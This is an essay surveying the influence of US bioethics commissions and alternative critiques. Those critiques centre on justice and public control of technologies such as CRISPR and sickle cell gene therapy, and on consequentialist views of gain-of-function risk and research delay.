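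Gray studied the individual reports of the National Commission and the President's Commission by searching legal, medical and news databases for citations and, in 1993, sending questionnaires to former members and senior staff. Twelve people from the National Commission and fourteen from the President's Commission replied, but the fourteen included only five of the eighteen commission members he had asked. Respondents were judging their own work, and Gray had worked for both commissions. He acknowledged that his methods were unlikely to bring out the harshest criticism. The answers are still informative because respondents called many of their own reports failures.

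| Report | Respondents who called it "very successful" | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| *The Belmont Report* (1978) | 10 of 12 | Review boards took up its principles |
| *Research Involving Children* (1977) | 9 of 12 | Federal regulations |
| Special study of new science (1978) | 1 of 12 | No citations in the legal and medical databases Gray searched |
| *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* (1983) | 12 of 14 | 36 citations in court cases |
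| *Defining Death* (1981) | 9 of 14 | State laws |
| *Protecting Human Subjects* (1981) | 1 of 14 | Uniform rules across federal agencies over the next decade |

The special study, the National Commission's broadest inquiry, had almost no lasting effect. Gray's explanation is that no influential commissioner or staff member cared about it and the contractor had little contact with the commission. On that account, the study's failure needn't mean that officials have no use for large questions. *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* took up large questions about dying patients and severely ill newborns, though Congress hadn't asked for it. Its commissioners chose the topic themselves after their work on the definition of death.

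RAND, an American policy research institute, studied a later body in *The National Bioethics Advisory Commission* (2003). The study tracks how presidents, Congress, agencies, professional societies and foreign governments responded to 120 recommendations in six reports. Wolf and colleagues cite the RAND and Institute of Medicine studies as evidence that commissions influenced researchers, agency guidelines, professional policies and law. Tracking responses is a good way to find recommendations that nobody acted on, but a less reliable way to show that a commission caused a policy, since an agency may adopt a recommendation it already favoured.

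Fetal research offers the closest thing to a comparison between having a commission and not having one. The Office of Technology Assessment recounts that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed its own rules in 1973, then revised them in 1974 and provoked a fierce argument in Congress. The National Commission later made similar recommendations, and people on all sides praised them. If the content had hardly changed, the source of the proposal probably mattered. This supports the procedural case, because a mixed group had deliberated in public and reached terms that opponents could accept. But tempers may also have cooled, and some politicians may have welcomed the chance to defer to a commission on a controversial issue.

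### Rules for research on human subjects

The clearest success of the procedural approach is the American system for protecting research subjects. According to Brian and Cook-Deegan, the National Commission's reports set the pattern of review boards, informed consent and related protections that federal regulations still follow. The pattern covers government-funded research and research on products that the Food and Drug Administration regulates. In 1981 the President's Commission recommended that all federal agencies use the same rules, and over the next decade they did.

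This is a strong case by the four tests for whether an argument changed a rule. The recommendations came before the regulations, and their content matches. The Tuskegee scandal, the main rival explanation, accounts for the demand for rules but not their content. The scope of the regulations fits the stated reasons less well. If people deserve protection because they are persons, it should not matter who pays for the experiment. Yet drug companies and agencies outside the health department ran most research on prisoners, and Gray notes that the department's rules did not bind them.

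The success also depended on agreement about the goal. After Tuskegee, hardly anyone defended using people without their knowledge, and the dispute was over how to prevent it. The forgotten 1981 report on uniform rules is evidence of this. The *Federal Register*, where agencies publish their regulations, cited it 37 times, more than any other report of the President's Commission. Gray suspects the members and staff took little satisfaction in it because they had reached the recommendation easily and it involved no real ethical conflict.

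### Defining death

The definition of death is a better test, because people's views depend partly on religion. A ventilator can keep a patient's heart and lungs working after the whole brain has stopped. Kansas passed a law in 1970 that recognised this condition as death, and other states followed with different wording, so in principle a person could be dead in one state and alive in another. In *Defining Death*, the President's Commission proposed a single standard that it had worked out with the main legal and medical associations. Under this standard, a person is dead after the irreversible loss either of circulation and breathing or of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem.

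Brian and Cook-Deegan write that all the states adopted statutes modelled on the report, while Gray, writing two decades earlier, counted a majority. Either figure is impressive for a commission that could only advise. But the change had already begun, driven by several of the other causes Gray identifies, including new medical practice, the need for transplant organs and earlier state laws. The commission made the law more uniform and sped up its adoption.

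The commission's argument for the rule was less successful than the rule itself. Former staff members told Gray that parts of the analysis were incoherent and that their director had largely suppressed dissent. One said the commission meant to defend the view most experts were coming to share, whether or not it had a theory to support it. The commission had argued that a body without a working brain is no longer an integrated organism. Doctors later described bodies that kept many integrated functions for months or longer after brain death. In 2008 the President's Council on Bioethics accepted that this undermined the original argument, and most of its members defended the same standard with a different one.

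Jonsen and Toulmin would not have been surprised that a rule stayed in force after the reason for it had been abandoned. Doctors, families and courts needed to know when treatment could stop and transplant surgery could begin, and they could agree on that while philosophers continued to argue about the theory. States could also make exceptions for dissenters, as New Jersey did in a 1991 law that bars doctors from using the brain-death standard for a patient whose religion rejects it. But leaving the theory unsettled can make the standard harder to revise. In 2023 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, suspended an attempt to revise it because the participants could not agree.

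### Advice that politicians use without taking it

A commission can be useful to a government that rejects its advice. Brian and Cook-Deegan describe some commissions that give policymakers time to think while tempers cool, and others that give politicians a position to distance themselves from. Their example of the second kind is the Human Embryo Research Panel, which the NIH convened to advise on which embryo research the government should fund. In 1994 the panel recommended that scientists be allowed to create embryos for some research, provided nobody implanted them. President Clinton rejected that proposal within hours. He accepted many of the panel's other recommendations, and could present them as moderate because he had publicly rejected the most controversial one.

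This helped Clinton, but it is less clear that it helped public deliberation. Clinton answered within hours, too soon to have thought much about the argument. The compromise also failed in 1996, when Congress passed its rider on embryo research. The episode mostly suggests that the panel's reasoning did not change a rule.

A later government can use advice that an earlier one set aside. In 1987 NIH scientists wanted to implant brain tissue from aborted fetuses into patients with Parkinson's disease. The health department halted funding for such transplants and had the NIH appoint a panel, which voted 17 to 4 in 1988 that the government could fund the work with careful safeguards. The Secretary of Health and Human Services extended the halt indefinitely anyway. Clinton lifted it in January 1993, soon after taking office as president. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the NIH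 was then told to base its guidelines on the panel's report.

### When members disagree about ends

Critics can fairly say that procedural commissions do best on subjects where people already agree about the goal. The President's Commission dealt with almost every pressing subject in bioethics except abortion. New York State's Task Force on Life and the Law, which began work in 1984, also avoided it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the state had enacted all of the task force's recommendations in some form, but this remarkable record partly reflects the choice of subjects. The Institute of Medicine listed research on fetuses and embryos among the questions left unresolved in the 1980s, when the country was sharply divided and had no effective public forum.

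Defenders can point to the National Commission's work on fetal research, where members who disagreed about abortion still agreed on rules. They can also argue that a body which debated ultimate ends would have done no better on embryos, and might have failed on dying patients as well. Appointments are another weakness, because a commission tends to share the politics of whoever chooses its members. Members of the President's Commission served staggered terms, so President Reagan was able to replace eight of the eleven in 1982, when the staff had already done much of the work on the last reports. Some respondents told Gray that the new members had watered down the report on access to health care. In *Free the National Bioethics Commission*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2003, the bioethicist Arthur Caplan complained that the White House had chosen the chair, staff director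 and members of Kass's Council to reflect President Bush's opposition to abortion. He added that Bush had settled his positions on stem cells and cloning without waiting for the Council's advice. The dates support him on stem cells, since Bush announced that policy and the Council itself in the same speech in August 2001.

Caplan wanted Congress to approve a new commission's chair, and the National Academies or other academic bodies to appoint most of its members. He also advised the commission to earn trust on less divisive subjects before taking up abortion, cloning or stem cells. Both proposals have problems. Congress had already tried overseeing a commission directly, the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee. It first met more than three years after the law that created it, and less than a week before the committee was due to expire. One of Caplan's suggested starting subjects was the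 moral need for national health insurance, which was close to the topic that had divided the President's Commission. Gray, more modestly, favoured fixed membership for the life of a commission, and thought electing its own chair had helped the National Commission.

A search for consensus can also hide disagreement, as the staff of *Defining Death* complained. A commission can remedy this fairly simply by publishing its dissents. The National Commission did so on fetuses and children, and its recommendations still became regulations. Brian and Cook-Deegan credit Kass's Council with showing the value of setting out competing arguments clearly. A commission that publishes dissent loses some authority with officials who want a single answer, but readers can see whether its members agreed about the reasons or only about the result.

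### No national commission since 2017

The United States still appears to have no national bioethics commission, although the National Academies have warned that the government is making important decisions without one. No successor to the 2017 commission has been publicly reported. In September 2025 a presidential order extended several of the health department's advisory committees until September 2027. None of those listed by McDermott+, a health policy consultancy, is about bioethics. They deal with HIV/AIDS, intellectual disabilities, radiation and workers' health, and sports and fitness. However, the order only continued existing committees, so a newly created commission would not appear in it.

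## The case for putting justice and public control first

Evans and the defenders of procedural commissions disagree about whether an official body should debate which ends to pursue. Other critics think both approaches start too late, after someone else has settled who will benefit and which questions are open. These critics make two claims, and a person can accept one without the other. The first is that the distribution of new technology tends to follow existing inequality, and that a system built around individual consent hides this. The second is that scientists should not define the question the public may answer.

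### What consent leaves out

The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts made the claim about distribution in *Killing the Black Body* (1997), a history of attempts to control Black women's childbearing in the United States. One of her examples is Norplant, a contraceptive implant that goes in the arm and works for about five years. In the early 1990s every state's Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, would pay to insert it, but some would not pay to remove it early without a medical reason. A woman could give fully informed consent, change her mind, and be unable to afford the removal. Expensive fertility clinics mostly served white couples. Roberts concluded that reproductive liberty is worth little if it is only a right to be left alone, because money and race have already limited a woman's choices.

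The sociologist Ruha Benjamin studied California's stem cell programme in *People's Science* (2013). In 2004 the state's voters had approved $3 billion for the research and added a right to conduct it to the state constitution, which contained no right to health care. Benjamin also described Black families who hesitated over stem cell transplants for children with sickle cell disease, a painful inherited blood disorder. People often attribute such hesitation to the memory of the Tuskegee syphilis study. Benjamin thought this explanation excused hospitals too easily, because patients also remembered staff who had recently doubted their pain. In 2016 she proposed "informed refusal" as a companion to informed consent, so that doctors would treat a patient's refusal as a judgment rather than a failure to understand.

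Paul Farmer, a physician and anthropologist who treated HIV and tuberculosis in rural Haiti, thought bioethics took its typical problems from rich hospitals. In "Rethinking Medical Ethics" (2004), he and Nicole Gastineau Campos complained that the field neglected people who die without any care while worrying about patients who get too much. Consent is also weaker evidence that a trial is fair when the participants are very poor. If a drug trial offers the only chance to see a doctor, a mother may understand every risk and still have no real alternative to enrolling.

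Research budgets give this claim some measurable support. *Comparison of US Federal and Foundation Funding of Research for Sickle Cell Disease and Cystic Fibrosis* (2020), by Faheem Farooq and colleagues, found that from 2008 to 2018 federal funding averaged about $2,800 for each American with cystic fibrosis, most of whom are white, and about $800 for each one with sickle cell disease. But technology does not always go to the wealthy. Smallpox vaccine reached the world's poorest villages because governments paid to take it there.

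Wider access would not solve a problem that Adrienne Asch, a bioethicist who was blind, raised in 1999. She argued that prenatal testing encourages parents to judge a future child by one trait alone. In her view, doctors told parents a good deal about impairments but little about how disabled people live, and much of the hardship came from schools, employers and buildings that could change. Her critics reply that a couple can decide against raising a disabled child without thinking less of disabled adults. Asch supported legal abortion and did not want to ban testing, but she wanted prospective parents to have better information. A 2008 federal law authorised programmes to provide it, but Congress did not fund them.

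### Who sets the question

Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, who study the politics of science, made the claim about authority in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), published in Issues in Science and Technology. Researchers had begun to use CRISPR, a cheap and precise gene-editing tool, on human embryos, and leading biologists wanted a model for governing it. They chose Asilomar, where scientists had agreed in 1975 on how to contain gene-splicing experiments. Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's developers, used Asilomar as the template for a meeting in Napa, California, in January 2015, according to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Hurlbut recounts in *Limits of Responsibility* (2015) that the Napa group called themselves "interested stakeholders" and proposed a worldwide moratorium on heritable changes.

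Jasanoff and her co-authors thought the biologists were relying on a myth, which the essay called "Asilomar-in-memory", in which scientists foresaw the dangers, dealt with them and earned the public's trust. Paul Berg, one of the organisers, wrote in 2008 that the meeting had let geneticists "push research to its limits" without endangering public health. Jasanoff and her co-authors saw two assumptions in this: that scientists have a right to go as far as they can, and that only a technical hazard could justify restraint. The organisers had excluded biosecurity and ethics from the agenda. They did not consider the deliberate release of engineered organisms either, because they felt unable to assess it reliably. Nobody came from the developing world. After experts have narrowed a question this way, people who raise a different one seem to have misunderstood the science.

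The essay is less convincing about the consequences. It interprets the long fight over genetically modified crops as citizens reopening questions that Asilomar had closed. But the fight was fiercest in Europe, where mad cow disease had recently damaged trust in food regulators, and drugs made with the same gene-splicing methods met far less resistance. A narrow agenda in 1975 cannot explain both reactions. This objection does not affect the claim about authority, which would hold even if the public had been content. Senator Kennedy complained at the time that the scientists were making public policy, and "making it in private".

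As a remedy, the three want societies to keep returning to the question itself, including whether to refuse a technology. They point to Germany, where 11 members of the national Ethics Council recommended in 2011 that doctors should never test IVF embryos for genetic disease. The majority of 13 recommended allowing it only under strict conditions, and parliament then did so. Saha and others later proposed a global observatory that would bring more people into the debate but would not give policy advice. These proposals set no obvious point at which deliberation should end. Almost every decision leaves somebody out, so a critic can always ask for more deliberation, and forbidding the work in the meantime is also a policy choice.

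Another reply, made in the 2021 essay "Gene Editing: How Can You Ask 'Whether' If You Don't Know 'How'?" (listed in The Hastings Center's *Ethics of Nature, Human Nature, and Biotechnology*), is that people need a model of responsible clinical use before they can judge whether to allow any use. This is right about risk and cost, but it is less persuasive for people who object to designing children at all, because a description of a well-run clinic would not answer their objection.

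Public control can also produce results that critics of inequality dislike. Benjamin criticised California's stem cell programme, which had a stronger public mandate than almost any other research programme because 59 per cent of voters had approved it.

### From genome ethics to racial justice

Justice was one of the three Belmont principles, but in research rules it mainly meant choosing subjects fairly. Geneticists themselves set up the first large programme to study wider questions. In 1988 James Watson, the new head of the NIH's part of the Human Genome Project, announced that some of its money would go to research on ethical, legal and social implications, known as ELSI. The share soon rose from about 3 per cent of the budget to 5, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993. Watson admitted to a defensive motive. *CRISPR Democracy* quotes him as saying that people might have taken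 the absence of such a programme as "evidence that I was a closet eugenicist".

ELSI paid for a lot of research on privacy, insurance and discrimination, but it gave the researchers no power over the genome project. A House committee complained in 1992 that the programme had no independent way to turn its findings into policy.

People working in global health brought a different idea of justice into bioethics. In 1997 the physicians Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe attacked trials in poor countries that gave some pregnant women with HIV a placebo, although doctors knew that the drug AZT could protect their babies. Defenders answered that those countries could not afford the full course, so researchers needed to know whether a shorter one was better than nothing. Farmer and others asked why the price should be taken as fixed. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a year of combination treatment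 for about $350, when the brand-name drugs cost $10,000 or more. Later that year, members of the World Trade Organization declared that patent rules should not stop countries from protecting public health. Campaigners had argued for the declaration, but cheap generic drugs had also made it practical.

After the police murder of George Floyd in 2020, and while Covid was killing Black Americans at higher rates than white ones, many bioethicists turned to race. Keisha Ray argued in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2021 that the field should address toxic landfills and refineries, which are disproportionately in Black, Latino and Indigenous neighbourhoods. That December, the journal remarked on bioethics' "growing interest in questions of justice", which it described more generally as questions of how collective interests constrain individual ones. That description is too broad, because eugenicists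 also thought that collective interests should constrain individuals, and Roberts wrote her book against policies of that kind.

Federal support for this work proved easy to withdraw. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end "equity-related" grants, and the NIH cancelled hundreds of awards, many of them for research on health disparities. A federal judge ruled in June that the cancellations were illegal, but in August the Supreme Court let them stand while the case continued. That month the NIH's director said the agency would favour disparities research aimed at solutions. The newer emphasis on race had depended largely on what agencies chose to fund, unlike the 5 per cent rule for ELSI, which is a statute that an executive order cannot repeal.

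### The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 is the genome ethics programme's best claim to have changed the law. In 1993, a task force set up by the programme's advisers recommended barring health insurers from refusing people because of their past, present or likely future health. In 1995, Representative Louise Slaughter introduced a bill that covered only genetic information. Francis Collins, who succeeded Watson, campaigned for a law for more than a decade. The Act passed the Senate by 95 to 0 and the House by 414 to 1.

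The Act stops health insurers from using genetic information to refuse cover or set premiums, and stops employers from using it to hire, fire or decide pay. Genetic information includes family medical history as well as test results, so an employer cannot reject a woman because her mother had Huntington's disease. The employment rules exempt firms with fewer than 15 workers, and the Act does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. The task force had also wanted to protect people who were already ill from higher health premiums. The Act did not do this, but the Affordable Care Act largely did from 2014.

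Justice arguments came before this law and appear in its text. The Act's findings cite the state sterilisation laws that rested on early genetics, and the sickle cell screening that some states forced on Black people in the 1970s. The Act's limits fit these arguments less well, because it does not cover life insurance. If it is unfair to penalise people for genes they did not choose, it is unfair there too. Insurers objected that people who knew they were at high risk would buy more cover, and that others would pay for it. Canada nevertheless passed a law in 2017 that covers contracts of every kind, and Florida extended protection to life insurance in 2020, so leaving it out of the Act was a political choice.

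Researchers and biotechnology companies also wanted the Act, because people who feared discrimination were refusing genetic tests and staying out of studies. One reason given in the findings is likewise that protection would let people take advantage of testing and new therapies. The law didn't require anyone to give up the technology, which helps explain the near-unanimous vote.

### Paying for sickle cell gene therapy

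The Food and Drug Administration approved the first two gene therapies for sickle cell disease, Casgevy and Lyfgenia, in December 2023. Doctors collect a patient's blood stem cells, the manufacturer alters their genes, and the patient has chemotherapy to clear the bone marrow before doctors return the cells. About 100,000 Americans have the disease, and more than 90 per cent of them are Black, according to BioSpace's *Sickle Cell Gene Therapies Casgevy and Lyfgenia Still Lacking Traction*. Around half of patients are on Medicaid. Casgevy costs $2.2 million and Lyfgenia $3.1 million, according to Shaw (2026), *Experts Pitch National Risk Pool to Fund Gene Therapy Access*.

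These prices threatened state budgets, so the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, negotiated with both manufacturers on the states' behalf. States that join pay a lower price and receive rebates if the treatment does not work as promised. CMS's *Innovation Insight* (2025) counted 33 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico as participants, and reported that 84 per cent of Medicaid patients with the disease lived in participating states. CMS's *CGT (Cell and Gene Therapy Access) Model* listed 34 participants by May 2026 but gives no results on access or health.

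Few people have had the treatment, according to the companies' own figures. BioSpace reports that 64 patients received Casgevy in 2025, some of them for beta thalassaemia, another blood disorder, and that just over 100 people in total had received Lyfgenia by early 2026. Casgevy use was rising, with 30 of the 64 treated in the last quarter. Money is only part of the reason so few have been treated. The treatment takes months and requires harsh chemotherapy that often causes infertility. Specialists told STAT that they often could not collect enough cells. Shaw reports that more than half of patients live outside any metropolitan area with an authorised centre. In July 2026 the FDA (2026) extended Casgevy to children as young as two, who are too young to bank eggs or sperm before the chemotherapy.

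Shaw also reports a proposal for a national fund to which every insurer would contribute. Its proponents estimated the cost for sickle cell disease at 11 cents per insured person per month. That figure is low mainly because they assumed that 5 per cent of 90,000 patients would be eligible and that 5 per cent of those would accept, which comes to about 225 people.

In October, the American Society of Hematology (2026) and its allies wrote to congressional leaders that many people with sickle cell disease still get uncoordinated and inconsistent ordinary care, a complaint Farmer would have recognised. They asked Congress to let states set up coordinated clinics for Medicaid patients. Such clinics would help far more people than the gene therapies do now.

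It is hard to say how much justice arguments influenced the payment model. CMS says it aims to improve access for people with a neglected disease. But the manufacturers needed buyers, and an existing law already let CMS test new ways of paying in order to cut costs or improve care, which was much easier than passing a new statute. The Biden administration designed the model. The Trump administration kept it, which officials could defend as a good bargain, but cancelled grants for the research on racial disparities that had explained why it was fair. On 27 October 2026, CMS announced that it would invite applications to add other therapies.

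### Can an argument about fairness stop a technology?

In both cases, justice arguments helped change the terms on which people encounter a technology but had no visible effect on whether it went ahead. The FDA approved the sickle cell therapies on evidence of safety and effectiveness, and no rule allowed it to refuse them because poor patients might go without. The pattern also makes sense logically, because if the complaint is that only rich people can have something useful, the natural remedy is to give it to more people.

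Someone who holds this view of justice can reply that asking only whether a technology went ahead is too narrow a test. For a patient who cannot pay, coverage rules determine whether a treatment is available. Concern about access also affects which technologies scientists develop. In 2024, for example, the Gates Foundation invested $50 million in Tessera Therapeutics, which is trying to correct the sickle cell mutation inside the body, without chemotherapy. If it succeeds, hospitals that could never offer Casgevy might be able to treat patients.

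Arguments about justice have sometimes stopped research. In 2002 the Navajo Nation imposed a moratorium on genetic studies within its jurisdiction, partly because its members feared losing control of their samples. The Navajo could do this because they had a government with legal power over researchers on their land. Black patients with sickle cell disease and disabled people who object to prenatal testing have no such government. The claim about authority therefore matters to the claim about distribution, because people who think a technology will harm them can rarely refuse it for their community unless they control an institution with the power to prohibit it.

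A more uncomfortable objection, from people who share these critics' concerns, is that asking how everyone will get a technology assumes it will arrive, and can make its arrival look like a matter of social justice. Jasanoff and her co-authors noticed the same assumption in the geneticist Craig Venter's remark about editing embryos, that "the question is when, not if". Companies can also use the language of social justice. In 2024 Vertex, which makes Casgevy, wanted to pay for Medicaid patients to preserve their fertility, and federal officials objected. According to BioWorld, Vertex replied that the government stood between "thousands of predominantly Black Americans" and the care they needed. Vertex had a commercial interest in this argument, but it may have been right.

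Roberts came to doubt that access was enough. In "Race, Gender, and Genetic Technologies" (2009) she observed that clinics had begun to market genetic screening to women of colour, whom the industry had once ignored. She feared that wider access would make each mother responsible for avoiding disability and relieve governments of the duty to support disabled children. Advocates can guard against this by stating what must be in place before a technology goes ahead. The Navajo moratorium, for example, was to last until the Nation had written its own rules for genetic research.

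## The case for putting consequences first: large-scale harm and the cost of delay

People who live near a virus laboratory, or on another continent, cannot refuse the risks of an experiment they have never heard of. Some critics say bioethicists have neglected these people and underrated the danger of very large accidents. Others think bioethicists are already too cautious, and that patients die waiting for treatments that bioethics delays. The two groups want opposite changes, but both judge research mainly by its consequences and complain that bioethicists consider only the people directly involved in the research.

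### People who never joined the experiment

In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died of smallpox. She worked above a laboratory that studied the virus, and an official inquiry concluded that the virus had escaped from there, though how it reached her remains uncertain. Her mother also caught smallpox but survived. Neither woman had taken part in a study, so nobody had asked for their consent.

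In *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research* (2015), Nicholas Evans, Marc Lipsitch and Meira Levinson write that research ethics had paid little attention to accidental laboratory infections. (Nicholas Evans is a philosopher, not the sociologist John Evans.) The field had concentrated on human subjects and left these infections to occupational health, as a danger to laboratory workers. That is reasonable for a germ that rarely spreads, but some gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new or stronger properties, creates influenza strains that could pass from person to person. An accident with one of these strains could kill people with no connection to the laboratory.

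The three proposed extending two rules from the Nuremberg Code. An experiment must promise results that benefit society and that no other method could supply, and its risks must be in proportion to its humanitarian benefit. These rules exist because researchers need a good justification for endangering some people to help others, whether or not those people have enrolled. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis commissioned by the NIH, Selgelid (2016) explains that Lipsitch and his colleagues also wanted reviewers to compare each risky experiment with safer ones. An experiment that creates a dangerous virus would have to offer enough extra benefit to justify the extra risk.

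American rules for human research did not require this. A review board weighs the risks to subjects against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge, but under federal regulations it is not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge. A study that infects ferrets has no human subjects, so it does not need such a board's approval. Biosafety committees check laboratory precautions, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported in 2024 that biological risk assessments tend to consider only laboratory staff and their communities. The federal Office for Human Research Protections held a workshop on the problem, and its *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021) acknowledged that there were no regulatory requirements to protect third parties.

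Studies with volunteers can endanger outsiders too. One speaker at the workshop described researchers who infect volunteers with gonorrhoea to test treatments, which puts the volunteers' sexual partners at risk. An expert panel faced a similar problem when it considered whether researchers could deliberately infect people with Zika, a virus that spreads through sex as well as mosquitoes and can damage a fetus. The panel decided the trial did not yet promise enough value to go ahead. In *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*, its members proposed a new review mechanism to address such questions in advance.

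The philosopher Nir Eyal wanted to go further and have independent reviewers examine every project that might result in a pandemic, whoever pays for it (*All research that might result in a pandemic must undergo external review*, 2023). He did not want a permanent moratorium, because some of this research helps scientists improve vaccines.

Eyal thought the risks to bystanders must be especially low because they have not consented. Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, replied that consent matters differently for research subjects and bystanders. Researchers use subjects as a means to their results, so they normally need the subjects' permission. They put bystanders at risk without using them, much as drivers do to pedestrians. Walen's distinction is a good answer to the claim that lack of consent alone makes the research wrong, since that rule would also forbid driving. It does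 not answer the objection about the scale of the possible harm, which could reach ten million deaths, far more than any driver could cause.

### Multiplying a small chance by a large harm

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has given the best-known argument for taking rare catastrophes seriously. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) is mainly about existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover. Ord thinks people neglect these risks partly because they have never experienced such a catastrophe, and partly because a billion deaths do not feel a thousand times worse than a million. He thinks concern should grow with the size of the harm, even when the chance is small.

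The usual way to weigh a possible harm is to multiply it by its probability, which gives the expected harm. Suppose an experiment is certain to save 1,000 lives by improving a vaccine, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected number of deaths is 10 million divided by 1,000, or 10,000. That is ten times the number of lives saved, even though the experiment will almost certainly save 1,000 people and kill nobody. If the chance of a pandemic is one in 10,000, the expected deaths equal the lives saved. If it is one in 100,000, the expected deaths fall to 100 and the experiment looks worthwhile.

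Small risks add up, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster should not be treated as zero. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, used the example of nuclear engineers who ignore any one-in-a-million chance that a component will fail. With enough components and enough days, a disaster becomes likely. Swazo (2013), in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, applied Parfit's reasoning to altered bird flu. Suppose an experiment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a pandemic. If laboratories ran it 1,000 times, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one pandemic would be about 63 per cent.

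Institutions have their own reasons to overlook such risks. In *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2017) argued that society often does more to prevent predictable deaths than to prevent the same expected number from a rare event. A hazard that kills ten people every year and one with a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of killing 10,000 both cause ten expected deaths a year. But an official who serves for four years will see about forty deaths from the steady hazard and will almost certainly leave office before the rare disaster happens.

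An experiment is not justified merely because its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, since a safer one might do better. Nicholas Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, imagined a study with a 90 per cent chance of saving 10 million people and a 0.01 per cent chance of killing a billion. Its net expected benefit is 8.9 million lives. An alternative with the same probabilities would save 9.9 million people or kill 10 million. Its net expected benefit is 8.909 million lives, which is 9,000 more. A reviewer who asked only whether the first study's benefits exceeded its risks would have approved it.

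### The people who die waiting

In August 2015, while scientists were debating a moratorium on some uses of CRISPR, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker told bioethicists to "get out of the way". His newspaper article, *The moral imperative for bioethics*, began with the burden of disease. In 2010 the world lost 2.5 billion years of healthy life to illness and early death, about a third of the possible total. Even a one-year delay to an effective treatment could therefore mean death or disability for millions.

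Pinker objected to moratoria and red tape based on principles such as dignity and social justice, or on harms in the distant future. He did not propose to abolish consent or the review of trials, but thought patients and research subjects already had ample protection. He argued that nobody can predict technology more than a few years ahead, so policies based on longer-range predictions will probably do more harm than good. People had once denounced vaccination, anaesthesia and in vitro fertilisation. Nineteen years after Dolly the sheep, parents were nowhere near giving their children genes for musical talent.

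Julian Savulescu, a philosopher at Oxford, largely agreed in *Should bioethics "get out of the way of research"?* (2015). He said that bioethics has a duty to support ethical and beneficial research as well as to avoid obstructing it. If a disease kills 100,000 people a year, he wrote, delaying a cure by a year loses 100,000 lives, although "we just cannot see whose lives". On this view, a committee that delays good research is responsible for the harm, just as it would be if it approved a dangerous trial.

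The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that the cure works. A committee reviews a project that may fail, and other work may be delaying the treatment anyway. These invented figures show how much the result depends on such assumptions. Each row adds one assumption to those above it.

| Assumption | Expected deaths from a one-year hold-up |
|---|---|
| The project will produce a cure that saves all 100,000 patients a year, and the cure arrives a full year late | 100,000 |
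| The project has only a 1 in 20 chance of success | 5,000 |
| The treatment saves half of the patients | 2,500 |
| Other work goes on during the review, so the treatment arrives only a month late | About 210 |

Even the last figure is large compared with the number of people at risk in most trials, so Savulescu's point holds under more realistic assumptions. But the table also leaves out any harm the review prevents. Pinker listed the painkiller Vioxx among the treatments that had disappointed people. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, so a year's delay would have spared some patients. A fair calculation has to subtract the harm review prevents from the harm it causes.

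Savulescu did not share Pinker's confidence in the existing safeguards. He thought ethics committees were obsessed with consent and paid too little attention to reducing expected harm. One of his examples was Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer who died in an asthma study in 2001. The researchers had not systematically reviewed the earlier literature, a step that Savulescu and two colleagues had recommended about five years before. He wanted less obstruction of good research and more vigilance about bad research. This position is easier to accept than Pinker's slogan, but it is also more difficult to turn into a rule.

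Critics soon noticed that Pinker's article was itself a piece of bioethics, a complaint the philosopher Christian Munthe made in *The Pinker Stinker And The One Bioethicist That Really Should Get Out* (2015). A more sympathetic reply, The Incidental Economist's *Steven Pinker is right about biotech and wrong about bioethics*, criticised his argument as poor but accepted his point about how to evaluate new biotechnology. The inconsistency matters most in his treatment of prediction. He called biomedical research "defiantly unpredictable" to dismiss distant harms, yet still counted large future benefits. If nobody can forecast the harms of a technology, it is hard to see how anyone can forecast the lives it will save. His best defence is that medicine has a long record of benefits, while many of the dystopias never arrived.

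### Doubts about the arithmetic

Both calculations need probabilities, and for a new technology these are often guesses. For example, published estimates of the risk of a laboratory escape differ by many orders of magnitude. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained why we should be especially suspicious of very low estimates. An expert's figure is the probability of disaster if the expert's argument is sound, but the argument may contain a mistake. Suppose an expert calculates a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation is wrong, and in that case the true risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure.

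This is a good reason to distrust reassuring numbers, but it does not make alarming ones reliable. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next century at about 1 in 30. In *Exaggerating the risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that Ord's evidence for high biological risk was weak. The dispute matters because anyone who counts trillions of future people can make almost any precaution look worthwhile by assigning a tiny probability to extinction. The case for protecting bystanders does not depend on counting future people, since a pandemic that killed 10 million people now alive would be bad enough.

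Totals also don't show who gains and who loses. The legal scholar Alta Charo, whom Selgelid quotes, pointed out that the benefits of gain-of-function research would go disproportionately to richer people and countries, which have better health care. A poor country could suffer the full effects of a pandemic but get very little of the vaccine. The argument from delay has a similar gap, because a faster cure saves only the patients who can get it. Someone who puts justice first would want to know how the benefits and harms are distributed before accepting either total.

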